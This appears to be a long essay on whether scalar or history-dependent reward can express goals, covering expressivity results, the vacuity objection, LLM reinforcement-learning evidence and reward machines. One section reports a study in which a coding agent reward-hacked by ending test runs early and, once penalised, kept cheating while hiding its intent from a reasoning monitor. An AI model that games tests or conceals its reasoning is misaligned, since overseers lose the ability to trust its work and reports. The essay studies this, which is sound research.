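Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that scalar reward cannot express everything we mean by goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* traces one failure to the completeness axiom, which requires any two options to be comparable. Evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and no fact settles which is better. But the reward hypothesis concerns the goals of an agent, and an organism doesn't have to compare itself with organisms in other niches to have goals.

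Bowling and colleagues' example of justice and mercy fits better. Suppose a judge thinks neither a strict sentence nor a lenient one is better. If they were equally good, slightly improving the strict sentence would make it better than the lenient one. Yet the judge may still think neither is better after that improvement. Numbers cannot represent this, because raising one of two equal numbers always breaks the tie. A longer history would not help, since the judge may already know everything relevant about both sentences.

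### Preferences between policies that produce the same histories

Abel and colleagues describe an agent whose action in its first state keeps it there, so it never reaches the second state. The agent's designer also cares which action it *would* have taken in the second state. Two policies that differ only in that action produce the same histories, so every reward gives them the same total.

Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, because they assume that preferences between policies depend only on the probabilities of histories. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) also excludes such cases by definition. Yet people do have such preferences. The courier's owner may want a robot that would report damage even if it never causes any. In practice the exclusion is narrow, because if there is any chance of damage, an honest robot and a dishonest one produce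 histories with different probabilities, and a reward can distinguish them.

Goals about what an agent is *able* to do are harder to express. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which doesn't require the agent ever to return. For any one environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward that ranks policies correctly, for instance by listing every state from which the agent can get back. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. They add that making such a list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is largely meant to do without.

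The proof is for Markov reward, but a small example shows that letting reward depend on history doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a robot can enter room X or room Y and stay there, and the goal is for it to be in a room it could leave. In one building only X has a door that opens from the inside, and in another only Y does. If the rooms look the same in both buildings and the robot never tries the door, its histories are the same in both. X is the better room in the first building and Y in the second, but a reward that depends only on the history must rank the rooms the same way in both. If the robot tries the door or sees a sign on it, the history records whether the door opens from the inside, and the reward can depend on that.

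### Which results about Markov reward carry over?

Skalse and Abate's main theorem covers goals that depend only on the expected totals J₁, …, Jₖ of several Markov rewards. If a single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as such a goal, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. No single Markov reward can therefore express lexicographic goals, constrained goals, maximising the lowest expected total, or meeting as many thresholds as possible, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets.

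The proof uses visit counts, which are how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected total reward is linear in these counts. If two policies have the same values of J₁ to Jₖ, the goal ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal totals. A linear quantity that stays the same whenever J₁ to Jₖ stay the same must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

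This argument still holds if we replace visit counts with the probabilities of whole histories, since expected reward is linear in those too. Skalse and Abate also point out that an agent trying to balance two rewards may need to remember how much of each it has received, whereas some memoryless policy always maximises a Markov reward. This intuition does not apply to history-dependent reward, because maximising it can also require memory.

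The argument does require that the agent can use its history. Suppose a robot faces the careful and risky options on two successive days and cannot remember the first day on the second. It takes the risk with the same probability p on both. At the end, it receives −81 if it took the risk twice, 9 if it took it once and −1 if it never did. Its expected reward is

−81p² + 18p(1 − p) − (1 − p)² = −100(p − 0.1)²,

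which is highest at p = 0.1. So for a robot with no memory, a history-dependent reward can make the 10% mixture the only optimum. If the robot gains a memory, however, it can earn 9 by taking the risk on exactly one of the two days, which is five times the rate the owner allows.

For this reason, results that assume memoryless policies need careful interpretation. Subramani and colleagues assume them when comparing 17 ways of specifying a goal by the rankings of policies each can express. They find that reward machines, temporal logic, limits of average reward, regularised reinforcement learning and non-linear functions of expected reward can each express a task that the other four cannot. With history-dependent reward and an agent that remembers, reward machines pose no new difficulty, because they average a number over histories. Regularised reinforcement learning and non-linear functions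 of expected reward do not generally reduce to a utility over histories. The first adds a bonus for a property of the policy itself, such as its randomness, and the second applies a function after the averaging.

Scalar rewards can express most temporal logic goals, since a formula is either true or false of each run. But some formulas about endless runs can be exceptions. Suppose the goal is to visit a charger infinitely often, and the total reward must settle at 1 for every endless run that does so and at 0 for every run that doesn't. The robot can keep visiting until its total passes 2/3, which must happen eventually, and then stay away until the total falls below 1/3. If it repeats this forever, it visits the charger infinitely often, but its total never settles. So no reward meets the requirement, even if it depends on the whole history.

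Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study goals that are concave functions of visit frequencies, such as exploring as evenly as possible or matching how often an expert visits each state and takes each action there. They note that an expected sum of fixed rewards generally cannot express such goals, and that the best policy may be random. For example, with a single choice between two actions, an agent that explores evenly must take each half the time, and no reward makes that the only optimum. Their reinforcement learning method can still pursue such goals by using a temporary reward that it recalculates as the policy changes.

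Miura's result applies when a designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A scalar Markov reward can put every acceptable policy above a threshold and every unacceptable one below it exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones. A vector reward with a threshold for each component can separate the two groups exactly when no single unacceptable policy has the same visit counts as a mixture of acceptable ones, which is a weaker condition. It needs at most one component per unacceptable policy.

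If we again replace visit counts with the probabilities of histories, Miura's test reveals a norm that history-dependent reward cannot express. Suppose a reception robot meets one visitor a day, who is equally likely to be a tenant or a guest. The owner is happy for it to greet everyone formally or everyone informally, but not to treat the two differently. Write r(T, F) for the reward for greeting a tenant formally, and so on, with G for a guest and I for an informal greeting. The two acceptable policies have expected rewards of

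½[r(T, F) + r(G, F)] and ½[r(T, I) + r(G, I)].

The two unacceptable ones have expected rewards of

½[r(T, F) + r(G, I)] and ½[r(T, I) + r(G, F)].

The two acceptable policies earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. A vector reward with two numbers can separate them. The first number is 1 for greeting a tenant formally, −1 for greeting a guest formally and 0 for an informal greeting. The second is the negative of the first. Under equal treatment, both average 0. Under unequal treatment, one of them averages −½, so the owner can rule it out by requiring both averages to be at least 0.

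I find no artificial precision in this norm: a rule of equal treatment is a comparison between people, and here no history contains both.

 If the history covers many days, a reward can compare how the robot greeted tenants with how it greeted guests.

### Writing the missing feature into the history

A defender can reply that these goals only seem inexpressible because the history leaves out something the owner cares about. Suppose the delivery robot observes a random number between 0 and 1 at the start of each run. Its reward is the task points, minus 20 for a breach if the number is above 0.1. The 10% mixture is now the only optimum, because the robot does best by taking the risk exactly when the number is 0.1 or lower, which earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

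But this reward works only because the designer knew that the risky policy always leads to a breach. If that policy led to a breach only half the time, the robot could take the risk in 20% of runs and earn 6 points while staying within the owner's limit. Under the reward, it would still take the risk in only 10% of runs and earn 5.5 points. The reward therefore expresses the best policy for the first environment, but not the owner's goal, which applies to both.

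In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem for John Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's preferences, which Skalse and Abate extend to reinforcement learning. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, and it is equally good for either to receive it. Independence implies that tossing a coin is just as good as giving the kidney to one of them outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance. Defenders of independence usually respond by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is then a different outcome from being passed over, so the toss can be better without violating independence.

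Without some limit, this defence can excuse any preferences. Someone might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If having an apple when the alternative was a banana counts as a different outcome from having an apple when the alternative was a cherry, even these preferences satisfy transitivity. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed to prevent this by distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness is such a difference, but which fruit was turned down is not, unless there is some further reason to care about it.

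Under Broome's rule, the delivery robot's reward can't depend on the random number if the breach is a damaged door, because the damage is just as bad after a low number as after a high one, and a door has no claim to a fair chance. If the breach instead means waking one of several neighbours, a fair draw between them might matter, and a reward that depends on the draw would express a real preference. Broome's rule therefore keeps the reward hypothesis from being vacuous, but only by relying on judgements about what it is rational to care about, which the mathematics of reward doesn't supply.

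Reinforcement learning also requires the feature to appear in somebody's observations. A coin toss is easy to observe, but nobody can observe what a robot would have done in a situation it never met without inspecting its program. If the designer observed more than the agent does, including the agent's policy, the designer could set the reward according to the policy's rank. Every ranking of policies that numbers can represent would then have a reward that expresses it, and the vacuity objection would be largely right.

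Moral philosophers have had a parallel debate about consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that theories usually seen as rivals to consequentialism can take the same form, if outcomes include the acts themselves and each agent has their own ranking. A rule against lying becomes a ranking on which my telling one lie is worse than other people telling several. Douglas Portmore gave a general method in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), which is to rank outcomes by whatever a theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right. The new version of the theory then counts the same acts as right, though possibly for different reasons.

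Much of this recipe also works for history-dependent reward, since a history includes the agent's own acts and the reward belongs to one agent. But the reward hypothesis requires both a ranking of outcomes and a way to rank gambles correctly by their expected reward, and the recipe alone does not guarantee the second.

Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the recipe fails for some theories even without gambles. Brown requires a single ranking for all agents, which Dreier and Portmore do not, but another of Brown's conditions also applies to reward. Some theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, but a ranking of finitely many acts has at least one at the top. Similarly, a reward can give every option a large negative number, but at least one option will still be optimal. A designer who treats "optimal" as "acceptable" therefore cannot express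 the judgement that no option is acceptable.

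## If some reward fits any behaviour, does "reward is enough" still say anything testable?

Most of the goals that scalar reward cannot express involve a ranking of several policies or a policy that acts at random. If we only want a reward that makes one deterministic policy optimal, we can always find one. A deterministic policy π picks a single action after each history. Let the reward at each step be

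rₜ = 1 if Aₜ = π(Hₜ), and rₜ = 0 otherwise.

Over 100 steps, an agent that follows π earns 100 points, and an agent that departs from it even once earns fewer. So π is the best policy in any environment, even if π is foolish. A robot that spins on the spot maximises a reward for spinning, and a chess player who gives away the queen on move ten maximises a reward that includes a point for doing so.

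Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) uses a similar construction for agents that maximise a utility over histories. The utility is 1 if every action in the history is the one the agent would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. Every agent can therefore be described as maximising such a utility, so these maximisers have no characteristic behaviour as a class.

If π uses only the current state, as a thermostat does, the construction gives a Markov reward. History-dependent reward extends the construction to policies that use memory, such as the courier's honest reporting. Anyone who finds it empty to say that a behaviour maximises some history-dependent reward should find it nearly as empty to say that a memoryless behaviour maximises some Markov reward.

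The vacuity objection is strongest when reward is meant to explain behaviour. Suppose a biologist claims that a squirrel maximises food, then watches it ignore a nut. The biologist can add a penalty for nuts near foxes, then another for nuts in the rain, and so on. Some reward will fit whatever the squirrel does, so no observation could show that the squirrel isn't maximising reward.

### Is the hypothesis circular?

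In TechTalks, Roitblat makes the related charge that "Reward is enough" defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then uses reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He compares this to Molière's joke about a student who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Roitblat also recalls Noam Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech by past rewards. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would infer that some feature of the painting had been linked to a reward for that word. If the person said "crooked" instead, Skinner could make the same inference about a different feature.

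Sutton nearly accepts part of this objection in AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*. He says that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If intelligence is defined that way, the claim that it comes from maximising reward can't be a discovery.

But *Reward is enough* also makes claims about particular abilities, such as memory, language and perception, and these claims aren't true by definition. Whether a squirrel needs memory to avoid hunger depends on where its food is. A squirrel in a forest where nuts are scarce in winter has to remember where it buried them, but one in a cage with a full bowl needs hardly any memory.

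This is why Silver and colleagues can concede that a designer could reward any behaviour directly, such as each grammatical sentence, and still call their own hypothesis "much stronger". We can separate three claims here:

- The fit claim: for any behaviour, there is some reward that the behaviour maximises.
- The demand claim: in a rich environment, an agent cannot maximise even a simple reward without many of the abilities we associate with intelligence.
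- The learning claim: agents that learn by trial and error to maximise such rewards will acquire those abilities in practice.

The policy-matching reward establishes the fit claim for every deterministic policy, but it is not evidence for or against the demand claim or the learning claim. The caged squirrel example shows how the demand claim could fail. The learning claim could fail even where the demand claim holds. For example, persuading people to help might be the best way to collect pebbles, but an agent might never discover this.

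Silver and colleagues present the learning claim as a conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. In the AIhub interview, Sutton likewise says reward is enough to specify the problem, but not to solve it.

Steven Byrnes objects in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that the hypothesis is either obvious or mostly false, depending on what counts as reward maximisation. If evolution counts, with reproductive success as the reward, the existence of humans already shows that reward maximisation can produce language and perception. If the term means learning within one lifetime from a single reward signal, it leaves out much of what brains do.

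Byrnes gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because that is when the bird most needs practice. A single signal can't easily do both, and Byrnes argues that separate signals evolved to solve this problem.

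The evolutionary reading is obvious only because we know how evolution turned out. The definition of reproductive success doesn't imply that it will lead to language, so the demand claim still has content on this reading. Byrnes also anticipates the reply that a system with several training signals is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learning agent. Silver and colleagues allow agents to learn from predictions and internal subgoals as well as reward. But if almost any learning method can count as part of a reward-maximising agent, the learning claim becomes easier to defend and harder to test.

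### What happens when the defender adds detail to the reward?

The pebble collector in *Reward is enough* has a reward that can be stated briefly, but collecting pebbles well might require many abilities, from understanding tides to persuading people to help. The agent might need so many because the world is difficult.

A critic could point out that the agent might also take pebbles from gardens, dig up a sea wall and lie to its helpers. Silver and colleagues themselves expect a reward-maximising agent to bluff when other agents make bluffing worthwhile. A defender who wants the agent to follow norms can respond in two ways.

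The defender can keep the simple reward and predict that the agent will learn to behave well because it loses pebbles when it behaves badly. People may stop helping a liar, and the police may confiscate stolen pebbles. This prediction is testable, but the simple reward gives the agent no reason to be honest when it can lie without being caught.

Alternatively, the defender can change the reward. The new reward might subtract 50 for taking a pebble without permission and 20 for lying, except about surprise parties. Since the reward can depend on the whole history, the defender can correct it for every case a critic raises. If the corrections continue until the reward lists the right action after every history, it becomes the policy-matching reward. It then fits honest conduct perfectly but doesn't explain it, because the defender wrote the honesty into it. The defender has kept the fit claim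 but given up the demand claim.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a similar argument about the kitchen robot. A robot that maximises cleanliness might destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, since they are the sources of mess. A designer could prevent this by adding constraints to the reward, but the robot then relies on an intelligent person to recheck them whenever the family gets a parakeet or has a toddler. Glukhov also considers entrepreneurs, whose motives include money, status and a sense of calling. If we combine these motives, and everything in the environment that affects them, into one reward, we can no longer tell what the entrepreneurs are trying to maximise.

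Psychology has a similar tension. De Font Reaulx describes two demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to correspond to an innate signal, but also be what the person is trying to achieve. Making the reward more detailed may help with the second demand but make the first harder to meet.

However, adding one norm to a reward doesn't make it a list of actions. To avoid taking pebbles without permission, the agent may have to recognise fences, read signs, ask who owns a beach and remember the answer. None of these abilities is specified in the reward, so the demand claim can still explain them. The defender has only given up the claim that respect for property would arise without being specified in the reward. A reward with a separate entry for every fence and every owner would leave the demand claim far less to explain.

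This dilemma also matters less for the reward hypothesis than for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. A designer who wants an honest pebble collector doesn't mind putting honesty into the reward. The reward hypothesis requires only that a reward can express the goal, and a detailed reward may do that well.

### What would count against the demand and learning claims?

To test the demand claim, researchers have to choose the environment and reward before they see the results. If they call an environment rich only after intelligent behaviour appears in it, the claim becomes circular again.

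Suppose researchers build a simulated coast with tides, seasons and fifty traders, and agree in advance that it is a rich environment. They could then train some agents without memory and others without the ability to communicate. If the agents without memory collect as many pebbles as the best agents with it, that is evidence that collecting pebbles on this coast doesn't require memory. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the researchers may not know the highest possible score, and a better agent might find a use for memory.

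Many such results would make it hard to believe a claim about what rich environments *typically* demand, though one wouldn't refute it. Silver and colleagues also predict that many different rewards will lead to similar abilities. Researchers could test this by replacing pebbles with shells, or with time survived. If an ability appeared only when the reward included a bonus for it, this would count against the demand claim, the learning claim or both.

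The learning claim is hard to refute as stated, because Silver and colleagues allow for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. If one algorithm fails, a better one might succeed. A testable version has to specify an algorithm, an ability and an amount of experience. For example, someone might predict that a particular agent will learn to negotiate with the traders within a billion steps.

Roitblat would expect many predictions like this to fail, because reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly like a bat, however useful flying would be. Roitblat also argues that AlphaZero had a lot of help from its designers, who gave it the rules, a way to represent possible moves as a tree, a method for searching that tree and a copy of itself to play against. Its success therefore supports the learning claim for a well-prepared agent in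 a simple environment, which is a much narrower claim than the one about general intelligence.

### Evidence from language models trained on simple rewards

Language models provide a more recent test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models. For one of them, R1-Zero, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model had no worked solutions to imitate during this training.

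R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The reward gave no credit for checking, so this is the sort of result the learning claim predicts.

The reward for correct answers led R1-Zero to check its work, but the model also mixed languages within a response, which made its reasoning hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the later R1 model, and found that this slightly reduced performance.

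But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so the reward may only have made existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts. With 256 independent attempts, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once. If reward training then raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training.

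Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better when allowed one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when allowed many attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model allowed 128 attempts per problem solved a share about 9 percentage points higher before reward training than after it. This fits Roitblat's view that reward selects from what is already there. It also suggests that training can make a model stop trying some approaches that occasionally work.

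Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They objected that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck, so they counted an attempt as successful only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems, even with many attempts.

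In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed on every attempt. This is better evidence of new abilities, although a model can fail hundreds of times and still have a very small chance of success. The starting model had also learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show what reward could do alone.

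Improvement during reward training doesn't always come from maximising the reward, either. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a mathematics model from the Qwen family with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. A random reward has the same expected total for every policy, so maximising it can't explain the gain. The researchers suggest that the training procedure strengthened useful behaviours the model already had, such as reasoning in computer code. Models from other families gained much less or nothing from random rewards. An experiment on the learning claim therefore needs a comparison with random rewards.

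In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI report a case in which an agent's ability increased but its respect for norms did not. They trained the agent to write programs that pass a set of tests, but a flaw in the setup let it end a run before all the tests had taken place and still receive the reward. It learned to do this, and to skip tests in other ways, across many of its tasks.

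Earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking. A second model detected 95% of these systematic hacks when it read the agent's written reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the agent's actions. The researchers then penalised the agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.

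The case supports the idea that agents acquire abilities that earn reward, since finding flaws in a test takes some skill, but it doesn't support the hope that norms will also emerge. It also shows that a reward explanation can be testable when we know the reward in advance. The researchers had written the reward themselves, so they couldn't later choose a different one to fit the agent's behaviour. An observer who knew that the reward depended on passing tests could have predicted cheating wherever the tests were easy to evade.

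### When does a reward explain behaviour?

With an animal, or a program whose training is secret, we usually have to infer the reward from behaviour. An inferred reward can still be informative if it is simple and predicts behaviour better than the alternatives.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to describe a system. A device description gives the system's response to each input. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually acts to achieve it. For example, the rules a Go program follows may fill a huge table of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A falling stone is easier to describe with Newton's laws than with a desire to reach the ground. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

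To compare the descriptions, they calculate how probable the observed behaviour is under each. Let M_d be its average probability under all the device descriptions, weighted by how plausible each one is at the start, and let M_g be the same average for agent descriptions. If the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices chose a direction based on the last move and the contents of the square ahead. Each number below is the negative natural logarithm of M_d or M_g, so a lower number means a better description.

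| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference is about 6.9, which makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The slow route to the blue balloon also looks like an agent's, even though it was far from optimal. The wall-following triangle looks like a device, although someone might say it wants to avoid walls.

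Suppose we try to justify that temptation by giving the triangle a policy-matching goal, which is to turn in a certain direction whenever it meets a wall. There are 24 combinations of last move and square ahead, with four possible moves for each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. If we allow a policy-matching goal for every rule, we have to spread the initial probability over all of them. The goals then have no advantage over the devices, because specifying the triangle's goal takes as much information as specifying its behaviour.

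This answers the vacuity objection without banning history-dependent reward. Orseau and colleagues' general definition lets reward depend on the whole history, but they also consider halving a reward's initial probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A reward with one extra bit of memory, like the courier's, may still be a good explanation. A reward that lists thousands of exceptions would have to predict the behaviour very well, because its initial probability is tiny.

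The method can also allow for changes of goal. In another test, the triangle moved towards one balloon and then went to the green one. With a fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. When the goal could change during the run, the agent description scored 30.3. Enough changes of goal could explain almost any behaviour, but each change makes the description less probable, so adding them helps only if they are rare.

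The result depends on the observer's starting assumptions. If we ignore computing time, a device description can include a general planning program and a goal, so it never has to be longer than an agent description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because agent descriptions are not penalised for planning. To correct this, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

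*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that every action is equally likely. The goal-based predictions treat better actions as more likely than worse ones, but allow for mistakes.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, knowing its goal turns a 50% guess into certainty, a gain of 1 bit per choice. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the gain is

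0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

If the mouse always goes left, the gain from assuming that it wants cheese is zero, since it reaches the cheese only half the time. But if we allow the goal of going left, the gain is 1 bit again. The measure is therefore uninformative if goals can be about the actions themselves. To avoid this, we must decide beforehand which outcomes a goal may concern, or penalise complicated goals as Orseau and colleagues do.

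Another test is to change the situation. If we move the cheese to a new part of the maze, a reward for eating it predicts that the mouse will take a new route, but a policy-matching reward predicts nothing until somebody specifies what the mouse will do after the move.

However, neither measure can show that reward produced the behaviour. A chess program trained only to copy grandmasters' moves may be easiest to describe as trying to win, even though it was never rewarded for winning.

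## Can a reward that depends on history be computed and learned from?

Suppose an agent can make one of two observations and take one of four actions at each step, so there are 8 possible transitions. Over 20 steps, there are 8²⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, possible histories. A computer that assigned rewards to a billion histories per second would need more than 36 years to finish.

A designer doesn't have to list the reward for every history. The rule "Subtract 6 points if the robot broke a glass and didn't report it" is one line, and a program can apply it to any history. Learning is harder. If the reward can be any function of histories, the agent can't infer the reward for one history from the reward for another, and after trying a million histories it has seen fewer than one in a trillion of the possible ones.

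Abel and colleagues study Markov reward partly because they doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, since the number of cases grows so quickly with the length of the history. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Maor Gaon and Ronen Brafman agree that the general definition is too complex to use, and they consider only rewards that a finite automaton can compute.

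### Rewards that arrive only at the end

Vamplew and colleagues raise two practical problems with rewards like the kitchen robot's, which equals the cleaning total if courtesy is at least 3 at the end of the evening and zero otherwise. The first is that nobody can calculate the reward until the evening ends, because courtesy might reach 3 and then fall again. If the robot takes 500 actions and then receives 4 points, it has little information about which actions produced them.

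A designer can reduce this delay by giving points for cleaning as it happens and subtracting them all at the end if courtesy is below 3. The robot that cleans through dinner earns 10 points and then loses them, while the robot that waits earns 4 and keeps them. The totals are the same as before, but the robot now gets immediate feedback about cleaning. It still gets no feedback about rudeness until the end.

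The second problem is that the robot's state must include a running total for each objective. A robot with 9 points for cleaning and 2 for courtesy should stop and be polite, because it has a lot to lose. A robot in the same kitchen with no cleaning points should probably start cleaning. If each total is a whole number from 0 to 10, two objectives multiply the number of states by up to 121, and four objectives by up to 14,641.

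Vamplew and colleagues ask why an agent that already has these totals should be trained on a single delayed number. They would instead give it the separate rewards and the rule for combining them. If the owners raised the courtesy threshold from 3 to 5, this agent might already have learned a suitable policy, whereas an agent trained on the single number would have to learn from the new reward. The second agent could, however, rescore its old histories under the new rule if it had stored them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that slow learning doesn't directly contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and that learning with several objectives usually takes more computation.

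### Reward machines

In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which handle rewards that depend on only a small summary of the history. A reward machine has a fixed number of memory states, a rule for moving between them when something relevant happens, and a rule that sets the reward from the memory state and the latest transition.

The norm about broken glasses needs two memory states:

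| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to report | Robot breaks a glass | Breakage to report | 0 |
| Breakage to report | Robot tells the owners | Nothing to report | 0 |
| Breakage to report | Evening ends | None | −6 |
| Nothing to report | Evening ends | None | 0 |

Anything else leaves the memory state unchanged and earns no reward. The machine sorts every possible history into one of two groups, however long the evening lasts.

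The agent then treats each pair of a memory state and an environment state as a single state. A machine with k memory states multiplies the number of states by at most k, so with two memory states, a kitchen with 1,000 states becomes one with at most 2,000. The reward is Markov in these combined states, so standard methods such as Q-learning work again. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. With the machine's memory added, the robot can learn that telling the owners saves 6 points after a breakage and nothing otherwise.

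The difficulty depends on how much the machine has to store. A limit of 10 breaches in 100 days takes 12 memory states, one for each count from 0 to 10 and one for anything higher. No finite machine can check that the number of reports equals the number of breakages when neither has a limit, because a machine with a fixed number of states can't count indefinitely.

### Learning the machine from experience

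A designer who has written a reward machine can give it to the agent, as with the courier robot's one bit of memory. If the agent doesn't know the rule behind its rewards, it has to work out the machine for itself. Gaon and Brafman describe a way to do this:

1. The agent explores with an ordinary learning method and stores each sequence of states and actions, with a note of whether it earned the reward.
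2. It arranges the stored sequences in a tree, with a separate memory state for every different beginning.
3. It merges memory states that appear to have the same future.
4. It adds the resulting memory to its state, replays the stored sequences to update its estimates, and starts exploring again.

For example, suppose a slot machine has several arms and pays out when the agent pulls arm 3 twice in a row and then arm 2. After one pull of either arm 1 or arm 2, the agent still needs 3, 3, 2 to win, so it can merge these two histories into one memory state. After one pull of arm 3, the shorter sequence 3, 2 also wins, so that history needs its own state. Merging lets the agent predict rewards for sequences it has never tried, but a wrong early merge can ruin the result.

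Gaon and Brafman also tried L*, an older algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular sequence earns the reward, which the agent answers by trying to carry out that sequence. The second is whether the current automaton is correct, which the agent checks by looking for a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. They prove that this version eventually finds an optimal policy if a finite automaton can compute the reward, the underlying learning method converges, and the agent keeps trying every action. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

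On four slot-machine tasks, ordinary Q-learning earned no reward. The environment had only one state, so the policy Q-learning found always chose the same arm. An agent given the correct automaton from the start found the best policy in fewer than 100,000 steps. Agents that had to learn the automaton did much better with L* than with merging.

The second test was a 5 × 5 grid with two stains to clean and two pieces of fruit to put in a basket. The robot moved in the intended direction only 60% of the time, and its other actions failed 40% of the time. Each experiment lasted 25 million steps. These are the results with R-max, a learning method that explores by assuming that actions it hasn't tried enough will earn the maximum reward:

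| What earned the extra reward | Automaton given | Learned by merging | Learned by L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking fruit after cleaning all stains | Best policy after about 2 million steps | Close to it after about 8 million | Little progress |
| The same, but only for the first fruit and paid three steps late | Best policy after about 1 million | Gradual improvement towards it | Did not converge |
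| Picking fruit after moving right twice | Best policy within about 10 million | Stuck on a worse policy | Best policy within about 10 million |
| The first and third rules together | Best policy after about 5 million | Worse policy after about 8 million | Worse policy after about 8 million |

L* has trouble here because the agent can't reliably carry out the sequences that L* queries. If each move succeeds 60% of the time, the agent completes a ten-move sequence about once in 165 attempts and a twenty-move sequence about once in 27,000. The researchers also had to shorten the stored sequences and reject any automaton with more than 20 states, because long sequences produced automata that were too large.

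Learning was slow even on these small problems. Gaon and Brafman cite earlier proofs that finding the right automaton from arbitrary examples is computationally hard. But the difficulty comes mainly from not telling the agent the rule. When the agent was given the automaton, R-max found the best policy on all four grid tasks.

### Turning norms into automata

A designer may prefer to write a norm as a sentence and have a program build the automaton. Temporal logic makes this possible. In a version for runs that end, called LTLf, a formula combines statements about single moments with operators such as "always", "at some point" and "until". The norm about glasses has this violation condition:

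at some point (breakage and (no report until the evening ends)).

A standard procedure turns any such formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. The agent can then add the automaton's state to its own, as with a reward machine.

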